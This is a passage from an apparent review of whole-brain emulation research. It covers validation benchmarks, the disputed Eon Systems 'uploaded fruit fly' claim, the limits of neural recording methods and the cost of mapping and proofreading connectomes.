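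Passive recordings cannot single out one correct model, so Zanichelli and colleagues propose benchmarks that would cover behaviour and responses to controlled interference as well as activity prediction. For behaviour, they cite the "embodied Turing test" that Zador and colleagues proposed in 2023, in which a virtual animal passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from a real animal's. An artificial beaver, for instance, might have to build a dam. The test does not assess what happens inside the model, so a simulation could pass it.

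Perturbation experiments are better at distinguishing an emulation from a model that has merely learned which neurons tend to be active together. Researchers would silence or activate the same neurons in the animal and in the model, then compare the effects on other neurons and on behaviour. A model that had learned only correlations would probably fail, because it would not capture which neurons drive the others.

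### Virtual tissue with a known circuit

When a model of a real brain fails such a test, the cause is hard to find because nobody has a complete description of the real circuit to check the model against. The scan may have missed synapses, the tracing software may have wrongly joined two neurons, or the modellers may have chosen the wrong equations.

The Carboncopies Foundation wants to begin with virtual brain tissue in which every neuron, every connection and the behaviour of each cell are known. *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) describes how the foundation's Brain Emulation Challenge would use this tissue. The organisers would generate it with their software platform, BrainGenix, then produce artificial scans of its structure and artificial recordings of its activity, like the data an experimenter would collect. Competing teams would try to work out the circuit from these data with their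 own methods. The organisers would then score each reconstruction against the original and show where it went wrong.

Researchers could also use such a system to find out how much data a method needs, by blurring the scans or recording fewer neurons until the reconstruction fails. The same experiments on real animals would be slow and expensive, and researchers still wouldn't know the correct answer.

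Success on artificial tissue would not show that a method works on a brain. Artificial tissue contains only the mechanisms its designers programmed. If real neurons also depend on signals from glia or on chemicals that drift between cells, a method could reconstruct the artificial circuit perfectly and still fail on a biological one. Real scans also have damage and distortions that artificial ones may not reproduce, and teams might learn to exploit regularities in the software that generates the tissue. Failure is more informative, because a method that cannot recover a simple, fully specified circuit is unlikely to recover a more complicated one. The foundation describes artificial data as a way to speed up method development and does not propose replacing biological data with it.

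The foundation presented the Challenge at its online workshop in February 2025. World Wide (2025), a listing site for research seminars, dates the event to 21 February, the day before the release date on the foundation's own site. At the same workshop, Philip Shiu presented the fly brain model mentioned above, and Janne Lappalainen described a model of the fly's visual system that combines the wiring with machine learning.

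Konrad Kording was more sceptical. Working out a circuit from data about its activity is an inverse problem, in which researchers reason backwards from effects to causes. He argued that such problems are fundamentally hard, particularly at large scale, and that solving them may require measurements of molecules. Razvan Marinescu proposed using simulated MRI scanners to calibrate large brain models against scans of living people. Randal Koene argued that progress depends on setting clear goals, choosing the right scale for each part of the model, and validating repeatedly.

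In the closing discussion, participants called for shared benchmarks, closer cooperation between subfields and more systematic use of existing data. According to the foundation's account, they broadly agreed that the ability to validate models had replaced the availability of data as the main bottleneck. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* concludes nearly the opposite, that the main barrier is the lack of more and better experimental data.

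The disagreement arises partly because people have different kinds of data in mind. In its newsletter, the Carboncopies foundation welcomes progress in mapping brain structure but acknowledges that detailed recordings from living brains remain hard to obtain. Zanichelli and colleagues find these recordings the most lacking. Modellers also need them to validate a model of a real brain, so the shortage also makes validation harder. Carboncopies has an interest in stressing validation because it is building a platform for it.

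The Challenge does not appear to have launched yet. Koene and colleagues showed a poster about it at the Society for Neuroscience meeting in November 2025, and the Carboncopies Foundation wrote that December that the launch was approaching. In its 2026 statement about the fly, the foundation said the Challenge was still in development. The foundation's homepage, which carries news from 2026, announces neither a launch nor any results. So no open competition has yet tested whether the method can separate good reconstruction techniques from bad ones.

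The foundation also helps to run a contest that uses real tissue. With the Brain Preservation Foundation, it offers $100,000 to the first team to read a non-trivial memory, or another learned function, from a static map of synapses. Success would be strong evidence that a connectome contains the information an emulation needs, at least for that memory. Nobody had won by the end of 2025, though four papers received $25,000 each that November for progress. Experts at the award event were still debating what makes a memory non-trivial, and whether a team must also reconstruct the circuit the animal uses to read it. The organisers have begun to write example studies to settle these points, and the Challenge is meant to supply an artificial version of each.

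### The "uploaded" fruit fly

In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted a video of a digital fly walking, grooming and feeding in a virtual world. Beside the fly, a cloud of dots shaped like a fly's brain flickered above the caption "simultaneous brain emulation". According to TechYes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, Wissner-Gross called it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors".

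A couple of days later Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, who had worked on hi-fi emulation at the 2024 Foresight workshop, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026), Andregg also called it "a real uploaded animal" and said that nobody knew what it experienced. The posts drew millions of views. At first Eon published no paper or detailed methods.

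The company had combined three existing models: the brain model by Shiu and colleagues, the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues, and NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body developed at the Swiss university EPFL. The Carboncopies Foundation called this a clever integration but said it was not an upload.

The foundation's main objection was that the body model already contained the routines for walking and grooming, and the brain model only switched them on and off. The body could turn even a badly timed or meaningless signal into a normal step. The foundation argued that replacing the brain model with a random number generator could still have produced something that looked like a fly. The virtual world was also so simple that there may have been only one sensible thing to do at each moment, such as grooming when dust built up, following a smell, or eating on reaching the food. Viewers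 therefore could not tell whether the brain model was making any decisions.

The flickering dots were also misleading because they showed activity in the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues, while the model by Shiu and colleagues sent the commands to the body. The visual model also does not describe any particular fly. Its builders made a template from many repeats of the same circuit and trained it on a visual task.

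A preprint posted about two weeks after the announcement supports the objection about the body. Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington posted it in response to Eon, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Brunton and colleagues used a neural network based on the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* to control the body of a digital fly. A worm has no legs, so its wiring cannot contain instructions for walking on six of them. The result shows that lifelike movement is poor evidence that the right brain is in control. It does not show that the brain model in Eon's demonstration contributed nothing. Showing that would require swapping out the brain in Eon's system.

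Eon replied with a technical post titled "How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly". AIChief's *It's a digital fly, but not what you think*, which retells reporting by The Verge, describes the post as much more cautious than the original announcements. The experts The Verge consulted still found it insufficient, and Andregg continued to call the fly a real uploaded animal. Eon argued in the post that it is worth testing how much of an animal's behaviour follows from its wiring and the relative strength of its connections. The Carboncopies Foundation accepted this aim but considered the demonstration a minimal test of it. Mindplex described the results as preliminary but encouraging.

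The critics are right to reject the word "upload". This fly walked because of routines in its body model, not the internal causes that make a living fly walk, so it does not meet the definition of an emulation. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* adds that much of the fly neuroscience community had expected a real upload to be decades away. The dispute has much less bearing on the underlying brain model, which its builders had already tested against experiments on living flies. Three months before the announcement, the Carboncopies newsletter had praised the same model as evidence that simple models can be surprisingly powerful when anatomy constrains them.

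Both sides had something at stake. Eon was trying to build a reputation and aimed to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 report, holds equity in the company. The Carboncopies Foundation offers investors and journalists paid assessments of brain emulation claims, and it used its statement to promote the Challenge. But readers can check its technical objections against the published models without relying on the foundation's neutrality.

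The foundation also suggested criteria for a convincing claim. Activity in the neurons that track the digital fly's heading should match that in a living fly. The digital fly should also move between internal states as a living fly does, and its neurons should show the right patterns even when it is doing nothing in particular. To count as an upload, it should also carry the memories or synaptic strengths of an individual fly. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, likewise look to functional tests to decide how much biological detail an emulation should keep. The foundation admits that researchers have not yet agreed on a full list of criteria.

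## Recording the activity of every neuron

Researchers can apply criteria like these only if they have recordings from a living animal to compare with the model. These must be separate from the recordings they used to fit the model, because a model with enough parameters can reproduce those and still fail on new ones.

Zanichelli and colleagues consider the shortage of such data a greater obstacle than hardware or algorithms, and attempts to model the worm support this view. White and colleagues published the wiring of the worm's 300 or so neurons in 1986, and Schons estimates that a single computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons. Modellers have therefore had a wiring diagram and enough computing power for decades, but they still lack a good model because nobody has measured how most of the neurons behave.

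Simeon and colleagues (2024) give an idea of how large the shortage is. They trained artificial neural networks on the first half of recordings from 284 worms and tested them on the second half. The networks predicted the worms' neural activity for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. Errors shrank steadily as the team added data. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, if that trend continued, predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

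More data do not always help, however. The team that built the video model for the zebrafish benchmark pretrained it on recordings from two other fish, but its predictions did not improve. This single result is weak evidence that modellers cannot simply pool recordings from different animals.

### Electrodes

An electrode picks up the voltage changes that a spike causes in the fluid around a neuron. Today's electrode arrays measure these changes 10,000 to 50,000 times a second, fast enough to catch every spike within range. A Neuropixels probe, a silicon needle common in mouse laboratories, has 960 recording sites, of which 384 can work at once. Experimenters can record hundreds to a few thousand neurons by inserting several probes. Some types of implant keep working for years.

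Each probe records only nearby neurons, and software has to match each spike to the neuron that produced it. Every additional probe damages tissue. Schons puts the usual maximum at about 1,000 neurons per implant. At that rate, a mouse brain would need 70,000 implants and a human brain 86 million.

Laboratories can cover more of the brain by pooling experiments. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of mouse researchers, inserted probes 547 times in 115 mice and covered 267 brain areas. But combining recordings from different mice cannot show how a neuron in one area affected a neuron in another at a given moment.

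Electrodes are the only way to record single neurons in a living human brain, since the optical methods would require genetic engineering. Surgeons have recorded up to about 100 neurons at once with a Neuropixels probe, typically for 10 to 20 minutes during an operation. According to the Foresight Institute, Sumner Norman of Caltech argued at the 2023 workshop that brain-computer interfaces are crucial for emulation but still have far fewer channels than the brain has neurons.

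### Calcium imaging

Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires. Calcium imaging detects this with a protein, usually a version of GCaMP, that glows under a laser when it binds calcium. Researchers often film the cells through a window in the skull.

The glow lags behind the spikes. One widely used version takes about 60 milliseconds to reach half its full brightness and about 150 milliseconds to fade by half, so spikes in quick succession merge. Newer versions respond within 2 to 7 milliseconds, but the microscope is usually slower. In a mouse, it typically scans a laser spot from point to point, and can film a single layer of tissue about 30 times a second but a volume of several layers only one to five times a second.

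*High-speed, cortex-wide volumetric recording of neuroactivity at cellular resolution* (Demas, Manley and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to scan many layers almost at once. The microscope splits each laser pulse into 30 copies, which reach the brain about 6.7 nanoseconds apart. The copies focus at depths about 16 micrometres apart, forming a column of light spots half a millimetre deep. The glow's arrival time at the detector shows which depth it came from, so a single sweep across the surface covers the whole volume. The team also measured only one point every 5 micrometres across the surface, just enough to tell cell bodies apart.

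With this microscope they recorded 1,065,289 neurons across both hemispheres of a mouse's cortex, 2.2 times a second for nine minutes. In a smaller volume they recorded about 207,000 neurons 4.7 times a second. The exact counts depend partly on the software, which started from the number of neurons expected in each volume.

Laser light gradually bleaches the protein and can injure the cells. Neurons replace the protein within hours to days, so experimenters can record again in later sessions. The MICrONS consortium, a project to map part of the mouse visual cortex, recorded about 75,000 neurons in 14 sessions of 80 minutes over six days. In most such experiments the mouse's head is fixed, which prevents much of its natural behaviour. Mice can move about while carrying a miniature microscope that weighs less than 3 grams, but it records only about 1,000 neurons at a time.

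### Voltage imaging

Voltage imaging can use a protein that sits in the neuron's outer membrane and changes brightness with the voltage across it. The images show spikes directly. They also show smaller voltage changes that don't trigger spikes, which calcium imaging misses. These smaller changes matter especially in the worm, where most neurons probably do not spike.

Voltage indicators give a weak signal. A 100-millivolt change, about the size of a spike, alters their brightness by only 2–50%, whereas calcium indicators can brighten by more than 1,000%. The membrane also has much less room for the protein than the cell's interior, and neighbouring membranes overlap in the image. Brighter lasers would improve the signal but damage the cells sooner, so most sessions last only minutes.

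Bai and colleagues (2024) recorded more than 300 neurons in mouse cortex 400 times a second for over 20 minutes. In the transparent zebrafish larva, Wang and colleagues (2023) recorded 25,000 to 33,000 neurons more than 200 times a second, although they presented data from only one fish. MIT's *High speed microscopy reveals electrical activity across brain* describes a microscope that follows neurons in every region of the fish's brain, though not necessarily every neuron, on a scale of milliseconds as they respond to ultraviolet light.

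*Optimized two-photon microscopy enables voltage imaging at multiple depths* (Makin, 2026) describes a microscope that covers wider and deeper areas and can film two layers of cortex at once. When experimenters stimulated a mouse's whiskers, the recordings showed neurons in the deeper layer responding first. Calcium imaging would often be too slow to show that order.

### How far the records fall short

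No one has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at the same time with single-neuron resolution. In the worm, the most recorded so far is about half. Atanas and colleagues (2023) filmed about 60 crawling worms for 16 minutes each and measured about 150 neurons in the head. Schons puts the share at less than a third for crawling worms and at half only for immobilised ones. The two counts may differ because software can follow a neuron that researchers have not identified. Movement is the main difficulty. A crawling worm's head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into loops that no current software can follow.

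Researchers have come closest to recording every neuron with the zebrafish larva. In 2013 Ahrens and colleagues recorded about 80,000 of its 100,000 neurons, roughly once a second. Coverage has not improved since then, and the recording used for ZAPBench includes about 72,000 neurons. Most of the progress has been in speed, although the ZAPBench recording was made at a similar rate to the 2013 one.

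The adult fly has only slightly more neurons than the fish larva, but air-filled breathing tubes run through its brain and scatter light. Gauthey and colleagues (2025) surgically removed the tubes and filmed the whole brain 28 times a second. Their images blurred together structures within about 10 micrometres of each other in depth, and most of the fly's central neurons have cell bodies 2–6 micrometres across.

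To compare such different recordings, Zanichelli and colleagues adapted a measure of the data rate:

data rate = number of neurons recorded at once × samples per second, counting at most 200

The cap of 200 samples a second per neuron keeps electrodes from dominating the comparison just because they sample quickly. Multiplying an animal's neuron count by 200 gives a target for a complete recording, which is 14 billion samples a second for a mouse, with its 70 million neurons, and 17.2 trillion for a human.

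| Recording | Neurons | Samples per second, capped | Data rate | Share of the animal's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, calcium imaging (2023) | about 150 | 1.7 | about 255 | 0.4% |
| Zebrafish larva, calcium imaging (2013) | about 80,000 | 1 | 80,000 | 0.4% |
| Zebrafish larva, voltage imaging (2023) | 25,000–33,000 | 200 | 5–6.6 million | 25–33% |
| Mouse cortex, calcium imaging (2021) | 1,065,289 | 2.2 | 2.3 million | 0.02% |
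| Mouse cortex, voltage imaging (2024) | about 300 | 200 | 60,000 | 0.0004% |

Demas and colleagues measured each neuron 2.2 times a second, so their million-neuron recording falls about 6,000 times short of the target for a mouse. Schons states that researchers can record a million cells about 20 times a second, which would give 20 million samples a second and fall only 700 times short. But the total Schons gives, on the order of a million samples a second, also fits a rate of about two rather than 20.

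According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the capacity to collect data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that pace, closing a 6,000-fold gap would take more than 50 years, even if no physical limit slowed progress. Their full report describes faster growth, about a hundredfold since 2008, at which rate it would take a little over 30 years. Such projections depend heavily on the period and recordings chosen.

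The measure also doesn't account for how long a recording lasts, and even the longest recordings cover less than a hundredth of an animal's life. It counts a faint, noisy sample the same as a clear one. The target of 200 samples a second is probably too high for the worm, whose neural activity mostly changes gradually. It may be too low where the exact timing of spikes matters, because it leaves 5 milliseconds between measurements.

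### Why modellers need perturbation

Even a complete recording would leave some parameters undetermined if the experimenters only watched. Suppose that neuron C receives input from neurons A and B, and that its response depends on the strengths of the two synapses, *w*A and *w*B:

response of C = (*w*A × activity of A) + (*w*B × activity of B)

If A and B always fire together at the same rate, the recording reveals only the sum of the two strengths. Strengths of 1 and 9 fit the data as well as 5 and 5, however long the recording lasts. If experimenters silence A, the remaining response depends on B alone, and they can calculate both strengths. Real neurons rarely fire in perfect synchrony, but many are strongly correlated, and an unrecorded neuron may be driving several of the recorded ones.

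Researchers can control single neurons with light by giving them the gene for a light-sensitive protein, a method called optogenetics. Imaging other neurons at the same time is difficult because the light used for one task can interfere with the other. Sharma and colleagues (2023) bred a worm strain that avoids this problem and has proteins for both control and imaging in every neuron.

Randi and colleagues (2023) carried out the most systematic experiment of this kind and found that signals in the worm often depart from its wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the experiment covered 23,433 pairs of neurons in the head. That is about a quarter of the almost 90,000 pairs that the worm's 300 neurons form if each direction is counted separately.

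### Signals outside the synapses

These mismatches between signals and wiring arise partly because neurons also release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift to any cell with a matching receptor, even if no synapse connects the two cells. A connectome made with an electron microscope doesn't show these routes. Many of the fast connections Randi and colleagues found depended on the packets in which neurons store neuropeptides. In the same year, Beets and colleagues identified 461 matching pairs of peptides and receptors in the worm.

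Barry Bentley made a similar argument at the 2023 workshop, mostly from passive recordings. According to the Foresight Institute, he said that synapses join only about 1% of the worm neurons whose activity is correlated. Two neurons can also be correlated because a third drives both, or because a signal passes from one to the other through a chain of synapses, so the figure does not show that the other 99% communicate by chemicals drifting between cells. His molecular evidence is more persuasive. He reported that most receptors in the worm are on cells that receive no synapse from the cells that produce the matching transmitter. Together with the stimulation experiment, this makes a good case that a worm model based on synapses alone would be incomplete.

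It is less clear whether the same is true of mammals, because the worm relies unusually heavily on signals of this kind. Still, chemists have detected between 500 and 850 peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them classical neuropeptides, and researchers have glowing sensors for only a few. They would therefore miss most neuropeptide signalling even if they could film every neuron.

Signals outside the synapses could also limit a promising shortcut for testing how neurons affect each other. A fly's 140,000 neurons form almost 20 billion pairs, far too many to test. Pospisil and colleagues (2024) propose testing only the roughly 2 million pairs joined by a synapse, about 0.01% of the total, on the assumption that other pairs have little direct effect on each other. If neuropeptides matter as much in the fly as they seem to in the worm, the shortcut would miss some of the connections that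 a model needs.

### Physical limits in mammals

Brain tissue scatters light. The infrared light Demas and colleagues used travels about 200 micrometres on average before it scatters. The share that reaches a depth *z* without scattering is e^(−*z*/200 µm), which is about 5% at 0.6 millimetres and less than 1% at 1 millimetre. If a mouse's brain were a cube, its centre would be almost 4 millimetres from the surface, and fewer than one photon in 100 million would reach it unscattered. Three-photon microscopes use longer wavelengths that scatter less, but they reach only 1 to 1.3 millimetres. They also heat the tissue more, so experimenters cannot make up for the losses just by raising the laser power.

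Speed would be a problem even in a transparent mouse. GCaMP keeps glowing for 6 to 7 nanoseconds after each pulse, so the laser has to light the spots in a column at least that far apart in time. This limits the microscope to about 141 million points a second. Even if every point fell on a different neuron, a complete mouse recording would need about 100 times as many points a second. In a transparent fish, microscopes can avoid this limit by photographing a whole layer at once, but scattering would blur the pictures deep in a mouse's brain. Sharing the laser among more neurons also leaves less light for each. Rupprecht (2021) compared published recordings and found that noise rose with the number of neurons unless the experimenters sampled more slowly.

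Sound travels through tissue more easily than light, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider ultrasound a possible way to record a whole mouse brain at the level of cells. Researchers have engineered gas-filled protein shells that reflect ultrasound differently when calcium levels change. These sensors take 3.5 seconds to reach half their full response, and the images cannot resolve details smaller than about 100 micrometres, several times the width of a neuron. Another method, "neural dust", would use ultrasound to power and read tiny implants scattered through the brain. It has worked in the nerves and muscles of rodents, but nobody has shown how to deliver and read millions of implants in a brain.

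Zanichelli and colleagues argue that no foreseeable method will record a whole mouse brain at useful speed, with neural dust as the only, speculative exception. They describe complete recordings of the human brain at single-neuron resolution as "permanently out of reach". The evidence for the mouse claim is strong for methods that use light or conventional electrodes. "Permanently" is harder to justify, since the physical arguments cover only known methods and the ethical objections to genetic engineering and extensive brain surgery could change.

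Partial recordings are a problem because a small sample of neurons misses patterns of activity that a larger one would contain. Manley and colleagues (2024) recorded up to a million neurons in mouse cortex and found that the number of independent patterns kept growing, without levelling off, as they included more cells.

### Small animals first

Modellers cannot expect complete recordings from a mouse or human, so Zanichelli and colleagues propose starting with animals in which nearly everything can be measured. Experimenters would record and perturb the neurons of a worm, fish or fly, then map the same animal's wiring and molecules. From the results, modellers would work out rules for how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour. They would then apply those rules to the connectome of a larger brain and check the predictions against whatever recordings they had.

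Each of the three small animals has a drawback. Haspel and colleagues (2023) have proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which they expect to take thousands of hours of experiments. This is probably the most achievable version of the plan, but few of the worm's neurons spike, so it may reveal little about mammals. The zebrafish larva is a vertebrate with spiking neurons, but its brain changes within hours as it grows. Stimulating each of its 100,000 neurons once, at ten seconds per test, would take more than 11 days, by which time its brain would have changed considerably. The adult fly is stable, and geneticists can precisely target particular types of neuron, but its breathing tubes make it the hardest of the three to film.

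The plan depends on rules learned in the fly and fish carrying over to mammals. Researchers can test this without recording a whole mouse brain, because the MICrONS consortium has already recorded neurons in about a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and then imaged the same tissue with an electron microscope. If the rules failed to predict how those neurons behaved, modellers would have to learn new ones from small pieces of mammalian brain, where they can still measure both structure and activity.

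## Mapping the wiring and correcting the map

Tests of such rules on that cubic millimetre of mouse cortex will use a mostly uncorrected map. Software traced the neurons through the electron-microscope images, but by January 2025 people had checked and repaired the axons of only about 1,700 of the roughly 120,000 neurons. Axons are the long fibres that carry a neuron's spikes to other cells. Correcting the software's mistakes has been by far the most expensive part of mapping a brain, so the estimated price of a mouse or human connectome depends mainly on how much of this work software can do.

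### From fixed tissue to traced neurons

Technicians fix a brain by pumping chemicals through the animal's blood vessels to hold the brain's cells in place. They then remove the brain and stain it with heavy metals such as osmium, which make membranes visible to an electron microscope. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between two cells at a synapse is 20–30 nanometres, so researchers want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that measure about 10–20 nanometres on each side.

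Some electron microscopes send a beam through sections 30–100 nanometres thick. Others scan the surface of a block, then a diamond knife or an ion beam removes a thin layer to expose the next. The fastest machines use 91 beams at once and capture up to 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that these machines average 100–200 million voxels a second over the long run, after allowing for downtime and sample changes.

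Software next aligns each image with its neighbours. Misaligned images are a leading cause of tracing errors, though the best programs now leave as few as 0.06% of image pairs misaligned. Segmentation software then groups the voxels that belong to the same cell. A flood-filling network, one of the most successful types, starts from a point inside a cell and keeps adding neighbouring voxels until it reaches the membrane. Finally, people proofread the result for split errors, where the software has cut one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, where it has joined different neurons into one.

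One mistake can spoil a large part of the map because it affects everything beyond that point, and a single mammalian neuron can have 8,000–30,000 synapses. If the software cuts an axon near the cell body, nobody can tell which neuron the synapses beyond the cut belong to. If it joins two neurons, each seems to have the other's connections as well as its own. A few more such errors can merge many cells into one.

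Even rare mistakes add up over the length of an axon. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images taken 20 nanometres apart. Suppose that the software follows it correctly from one image to the next 99.99% of the time, and that its mistakes are independent. The chance of reaching the end without a mistake is then:

0.9999^50,000 ≈ 0.7%

Mistakes in real reconstructions cluster where a section is missing or damaged. Park, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) report in *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* that lost sections forced the MICrONS team to divide its cubic millimetre of tissue into parts and reconstruct them separately. In the largest part, correcting about 1,500 cells for a release took more than a million edits, or over 600 per cell.

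Mammalian neurons are harder to correct than a fly's because they are larger and branch more. Schons puts the time at 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues also give 40 hours, based on a private communication. Their figure is for a pyramidal cell, one of the hardest types in the cortex, and covers only the part of its axon near the cell body.

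### Finished and unfinished maps

Only small animals have complete connectomes. This was the position in September 2025:

| Animal | Tissue imaged | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | About ten whole nervous systems | All |
| Fruit fly, adult | A female brain; a male brain with its nerve cord | Both; another female nervous system in progress |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain, several times | In progress |
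| Mouse | 1 mm³ of visual cortex | About 1,700 neurons |
| Human | About 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | 104 neurons |

Schons gave the same totals for worms and flies in 2026. The team that made the ZAPBench recordings expected to finish the fish's connectome that year.

The MICrONS Consortium counts more than 200,000 cells of all kinds and half a billion synapses in the mouse sample. The researchers can follow the axons of corrected neurons into neighbouring areas of cortex and identify up to thousands of connections per cell. Modellers can use these neurons now, but most of the other reconstructions still have gaps and false joins.

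The human sample came from a patient who had surgery for epilepsy. Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024) cut it into 5,019 sections and spent a year imaging them, according to Popular Science's *See the most detailed map of human brain matter ever created*. Their software identified about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses. The sample is less than a millionth of a human brain, and the 104 corrected neurons are fewer than 1% of the sample's neurons.

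American researchers have begun to image larger pieces of mouse brain. A Harvard-led project aims to map 10 cubic millimetres of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Changes in federal funding priorities affected the project in 2025, but it appears to be continuing. The Allen Institute is leading another project, which uses two 91-beam microscopes to image up to 10 cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of a mouse brain, over five years. A whole mouse brain is 40 to 50 times as large, so imaging one in the same time should take 80 to 100 microscopes, rather than the 40 to 50 that Zanichelli and colleagues infer. Fewer may be needed if the team spends part of the five years building its equipment and software.

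### The cost of correcting a mouse or human map

The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent work on small animals has cost about $100 per neuron, which fits the zebrafish project's cost of just over $10 million for about 100,000 neurons.

The Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that mapping the wiring of a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Proofreading would cost $100–300 for each of the brain's 70 million neurons. Wellcome expected 20 electron microscopes to run for about five years and the whole project to take up to 17 years.

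E11 Bio (2024), Andrew Payne's non-profit, adapted these figures into a yearly budget. Imaging would cost $300 million over five years, alignment and segmentation $400 million a year for two years, and proofreading $2 billion a year. If each stage began when the last one ended, the 17-year schedule would leave ten years for proofreading, at a cost of $20 billion. E11 Bio puts proofreading at more than 95% of the total cost, which is about right for the top of Wellcome's range. At the bottom of the range, proofreading's share would be about 86%.

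Zanichelli and colleagues write that proofreading a mouse brain could cost "upwards of $1 billion", which is far below Wellcome's range. It is also hard to reconcile with their own figure of $400 per neuron, which assumes 40 hours of work at $10 an hour. At that rate, proofreading 70 million neurons would cost $28 billion. That is probably too high because many neurons are simpler than a pyramidal cell, but to reach $1 billion at that wage, each neuron would have to take less than 90 minutes on average.

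In the human sample, expert reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. The same effort for a whole brain would be:

3.5 hours × 86 billion neurons ≈ 300 billion hours

That is a year's work for about 150 million people. It may be an underestimate, because the sample was a slab only 0.17 millimetres thick and most axons ran out of it before the reviewers had to follow them very far. It may also be an overestimate, because about 69 billion human neurons are in the cerebellum, where most cells are small and have few dendrites. Either way, nobody could map a human brain with the methods used on this sample.

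Schons wrote in 2026 that new methods had opened a path to a complete mouse connectome for $100 million, including imaging:

$100 million ÷ 70 million neurons ≈ $1.43 per neuron

Later in the same essay, Schons puts the cost of a first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions", so $1.43 is the optimistic end of the estimate.

| Map | What the figure covers | Cost per neuron |
|---|---|---|
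| Worm, 1986 | Whole map | about $16,500 |
| Recent small animals | Whole map | about $100 |
| Mouse, Wellcome, 2023 | Proofreading | $100–300 |
| Mouse pyramidal cell, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2025 | Proofreading the nearby axon | about $400 |
| Mouse, Schons, 2026 | Whole map | about $1.43 |

The fall from hundreds of dollars to less than two is a forecast. Schons bases it on expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and an AI system called PATHFINDER. Researchers have tested each of these on small pieces of mouse brain.

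### Expansion microscopy

Ordinary light microscopes cannot separate objects closer together than about 200–300 nanometres, which is much too coarse for tracing axons. Expansion microscopy avoids this limit by enlarging the tissue. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues, 2025) describes LICONN, the first version good enough to trace every cell in a sample.

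They pump a fixative containing a gel ingredient through the mouse's blood vessels and chemically attach the brain's proteins to a gel. Heat and chemicals loosen the tissue, and the gel swells about fourfold in water. A second gel, which does not swell, keeps the sample from shrinking while a third gel forms. The third then swells until the tissue is about 16 times its original size in each direction. A dye that attaches to most proteins makes the cells visible, and a standard microscope can resolve details that were originally about 20 nanometres apart across the image and 50 nanometres apart in depth.

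The largest sample was about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, which took 6.5 hours to image. To test whether people could trace axons in such images, the team used mice in which a few neurons contained a green fluorescent protein. Two people traced 37 stretches of axon, totalling 880 micrometres, without seeing the green signal. They compared their results and agreed on a path for each stretch, and the team checked these paths against the signal. One path was wrong, a rate of 1.1 errors per millimetre.

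The estimate rests on only one error, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower. The branches of a cortical neuron's axon can total centimetres in length, so even 1.1 errors per millimetre would leave many errors in every cell.

In a similar test on dendrites, the tracers found 259 of 289 spines, the small bumps where dendrites receive many of their excitatory signals. An expert who searched other parts of the cortex could connect 285 of 306 spine heads to a dendrite. A map that missed 7–10% of spines would lose a similar share of the synapses on spines. Tavakoli and colleagues also trained flood-filling networks, which were developed for electron microscopy, on their own images. They used the networks to trace a larger volume automatically, though people still had to correct the result.

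LICONN also shows molecules that electron microscopes miss, because antibodies can mark proteins in the same sample. This lets researchers tell excitatory from inhibitory synapses and could help modellers estimate how each synapse behaves. The main drawback is LICONN's speed of 17 million voxels a second, about a tenth of what a 91-beam electron microscope averages. But it used a standard microscope rather than a scarce machine that can cost millions of dollars.

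### Protein barcodes

Software that traces a neuron by its shape has to follow it without a break. If every neuron carried its own label, software could match the pieces on either side of a gap. Brainbow, introduced in 2007, gave neurons random mixtures of fluorescent proteins, but could produce only about 100 distinguishable colours.

Park and colleagues, many of them at E11 Bio, use 18 proteins that antibodies can tell apart. They inject a mouse's brain with a mixture of viruses, each carrying the gene for one protein. Every neuron takes up a random selection, and the presence or absence of each protein forms one of 2^18 possible barcodes, or about 262,000. The team then expands the tissue fivefold. They stain, image and wash it repeatedly because a microscope can distinguish only a few colours at a time.

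A hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus contained 298 cell bodies. Of these, 146 had at least one of the proteins, and about 80% of those labelled cells had a code that no other cell in the sample shared. So only about 40% of all the cells had a unique code.

For labelled neurons, combining the barcodes with information about shape cut the number of corrections the software needed from 1,466 to 690. Park and colleagues report an eightfold increase in the expected distance the software can trace before making an error. The baseline was single-colour images of the same kind of tissue, so the result does not show how the method compares with electron microscopy.

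Park and colleagues also used the barcodes for automatic proofreading, in which software rejoins nearby fragments whose codes match. They measured errors by variation of information, a score for which lower is better. Proofreading reduced the part of the score that reflects splits from 0.144 to 0.057, but false joins raised the part that reflects merges from 0.010 to 0.029. The software bridged small gaps in the real tissue, and the team tested it on simulated gaps of up to hundreds of micrometres.

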